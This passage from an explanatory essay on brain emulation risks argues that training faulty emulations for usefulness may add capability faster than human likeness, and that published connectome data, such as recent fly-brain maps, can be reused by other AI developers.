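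Builders could train an emulation to do more than form habits by changing which outcomes are valuable between trials, signalling each change, and rewarding the emulation only when it adjusts. To do well, the network would have to take outcomes into account. This is a realistic way to make a reflexive emulation goal-directed, but its goals would then depend largely on the training programme.

### Why skill may grow faster than likeness

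People who accept the danger argument see this kind of training as part of the problem. Every project will have gaps in its data, and machine learning is the obvious way to fill them. But usefulness is much easier to score than human likeness. A program can check thousands of answers to mathematical problems in a second, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a mind is still decent. Filling each gap by training is therefore likely to add more capability than human likeness, and the project ends up with a competent mixture of human and artificial parts.

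Degeneracy makes this more likely, because a task usually has many solutions and the brain uses only one of them. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task with the same error measure reached structurally different solutions. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) treats it as an open question why biology uses the solutions it does. Training based only on the score does not favor the human solution over others that score equally well.

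Training an emulation to give the answers that the original person gave is of limited help, because a system can match those answers by another method and then behave differently from the person in situations the data did not cover. The simulated fly's legs in the digital sphinx moved like a real fly's because the training rewarded that movement, even though nothing inside the model resembled a fly's brain.

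Training can also bring a model closer to the brain, as it did for Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system. In Chen and colleagues' cortex model, the distribution of firing rates became more like that recorded in mice as accuracy rose, though the training also penalised unrealistically high rates. Development and learning fine-tune much of a real brain, so some modellers defend training as a rough substitute for them.

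In these successes, the modellers kept much of the circuit's real structure and chose tasks that the circuit plausibly performs in the animal. A fly's visual system is largely for seeing movement, so a model that has the same wiring and does this well may well do it in the same way. No part of the human brain evolved to answer customers' emails, so a company that trained a faulty emulation on such work would have little reason to expect it to become more like the person who was scanned, and little commercial reason to check.

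The argument does not show that the resulting system would have harmful goals. Training for usefulness could produce an obedient worker with few wants of its own, or a set of skills that needs constant prompting. But the argument does give reason to doubt that a working emulation must be humane because it came from a human. If an emulation works largely because of training, its makers would need the same kinds of safety testing as for any other trained AI.

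### The emulation acts, or someone reuses its parts

A partial emulation could do harm by pursuing a harmful goal itself, or by supplying a component or a method to another AI system. Incoherence makes only the first less likely. An emulation that convulsed whenever its builders connected all its regions could still contain an excellent model of the visual cortex. Chen and colleagues' model of a patch of mouse cortex solves five visual tasks without having goals. A developer could use such a model in another AI system even if the rest of the mouse emulation didn't work, and the goals would then come from that system.

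Once researchers have published their work, others can reuse it without their cooperation. In September 2026 Google Research, the Janelia research campus and their partners released a map of a male fly's central nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons. According to TechSpot, developers were soon using it to train simulated fly brains to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. One developer told followers that his program stimulates two of the simulated fly's dopamine neurons whenever the player takes damage (Gizmodo, 2026). In a video of the Super Mario project, Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls.

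These experiments show how quickly data can spread, but not that the data makes AI more capable. The control experiments are better evidence on that point. In both FlyGM and the mouse cortex model, networks with real wiring learned faster than those with shuffled or random wiring, which gives some support to the idea that brains contain structure worth copying into AI. Jin and colleagues suggest using connectomes as starting points in the search for better AI designs.

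The practical gain so far looks small. FlyGM's teacher was an ordinary artificial network that could already make the same body walk and fly, and FlyGM needs more memory and computation per step than such networks do. Developers also have powerful language models that were built with little use of detailed brain maps. A team that could afford to train a faulty emulation until it was useful could usually spend the money on a conventional system instead, without first scanning a brain.

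Some components would also be more valuable than others. AI systems already hold a great deal of knowledge, so a frozen copy of what one person knows would add little. A method for learning as much from a few examples as people do could be far more valuable. An emulation project would need to understand this kind of learning to keep its emulation accurate for days, and the method might be useful to other developers long before the whole emulation could hold a conversation.

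The same replacement test applies to both dangers. If a shuffled brain does as well as the copied one, the copied wiring is not what makes the repaired system capable, and others would gain little by taking it. If the real wiring does much better, both dangers are more serious. They can also merge if engineers keep replacing faulty regions with trained networks. The engineers will eventually have an AI system that contains some brain parts, and its aims will depend more on the rewards used in training than on the person who was scanned.
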